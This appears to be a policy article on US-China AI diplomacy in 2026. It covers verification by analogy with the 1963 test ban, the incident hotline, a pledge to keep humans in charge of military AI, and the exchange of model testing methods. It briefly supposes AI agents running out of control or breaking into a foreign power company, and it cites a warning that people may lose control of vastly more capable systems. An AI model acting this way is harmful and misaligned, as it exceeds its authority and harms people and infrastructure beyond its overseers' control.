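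Sabotage can deter a dangerous project only if rivals recognise the project in time. A bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research until late, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Suppose that one large project in 20 is dangerous, and that spies correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About two thirds of the alarms would then be false. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects and risk retaliation, while one that waited for certainty might act too late to stop a dangerous project.

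Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta. On 22 November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves, and asked researchers to change course.

### What one state can check about another

The nuclear powers faced a similar problem with weapons tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the country responsible, for example by collecting radioactive dust that had drifted across borders. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites more often than the Soviets would allow, so the treaty left out underground tests, which continued for decades. The treaty greatly reduced the rest of the world's exposure to fallout, though it did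 not end the arms race.

An AI treaty on the same principle would cover what outsiders can see. Publishing a model's weights is the closest counterpart to a nuclear test in the atmosphere, because everyone can observe it and the harm crosses borders. The two countries could ban the publication of models above an agreed level of cyber or biological capability, and either could download a suspicious model and test it. But a single forbidden publication could do lasting damage, whereas one more atmospheric test added only a little to the fallout. Because detection would come after publication, it would help only if the expected penalty deterred the first violation.

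Large data centres are also hard to hide. They use as much electricity as a town, and satellites can photograph their construction and cooling equipment. Sales of advanced chips leave records. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A country can also rent computing power abroad, and developers can improve an existing model with far less computing than they needed to train it.

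A pause in training therefore resembles the ban on underground tests that negotiators could not agree on in 1963. Verifying a pause would require inspectors in data centres or monitoring devices on chips, and each country would suspect the other of using them to steal secrets. A foreign government could hardly rely on developers' announcements, since OpenAI waited three weeks to announce that it had resumed training.

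The more both states fear a disaster, the less reliable the checks need to be. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, when two equal states face a disaster whose harm is set at 2, each must be about 79 per cent sure that the other will pause before it pauses too. When the harm is set at 5, each need be only about 20 per cent sure. Shared research on the dangers could therefore make up for some weakness in the inspections. Tan warns that verification slows a race in its early stages but becomes unstable near the end, when a state may be able to break the agreement and finish before others react.

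France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out fewer of the leading developers than the test ban did, but it would not bind a company that moved its work to a third country.

### The September agreement and what followed

The talks began as part of trade policy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue in New York in September, during a round of economic negotiations. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, the US trade representative said that chip export controls were not on the agenda. Less than two weeks before the dialogue, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling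 US models, but the Chinese side still attended. Keeping these disputes separate made it easier to talk, but it also excluded export controls, the policy that most affects the AI race.

After the summit in Washington, each government published its own account, with nearly identical promises in different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two. The White House announced on 25 September that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would meet again "by November 2026" and had agreed to create a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, published the next day, refers to an "AI Dialogue", a meeting "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*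 (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

Neither passage defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Huxiu identified a further dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. The consultant Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. Without reports from companies, an official might learn of a runaway AI agent from the country it had attacked.

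The channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other, because both gain from avoiding an accidental war. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack, as Christopher LaRoche noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A prompt warning with technical details would be more convincing than a denial a week later. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

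Huxiu recounts a CNN report of a mistake that might have had such consequences. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the analysis and had the mission cancelled. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. A hotline would have helped only if someone had doubted the analysis early enough to ask China about the ship.

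Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's Foreign Ministry said that AI should remain under human control but named no limits on military systems. The agreement Bessent described is much broader but less precise than the promise Xi and President Biden made in 2024 to leave decisions on the use of nuclear weapons to people.

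Compliance would also be very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation. A country hit by a missile can't tell from the strike whether an officer chose the target, approved a computer's choice in two seconds or had no part in the decision. The attacker's records could show the difference, but no army is likely to hand those to its rival.

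Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, a clear change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details or timetable. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* quotes a Chinese state account in which Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks but did not mention joint rules. The same day, Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The new chip restrictions had come four days earlier.

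The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This may be the most practical item on the list, because neither country has to give up its chips or its lead to learn how the other tests for danger. Each would still have to decide how much to reveal, since a good test of a model's ability to attack also shows where the tester's defences are weak. Chan considered a broader bargain, or an arms control treaty for AI, very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
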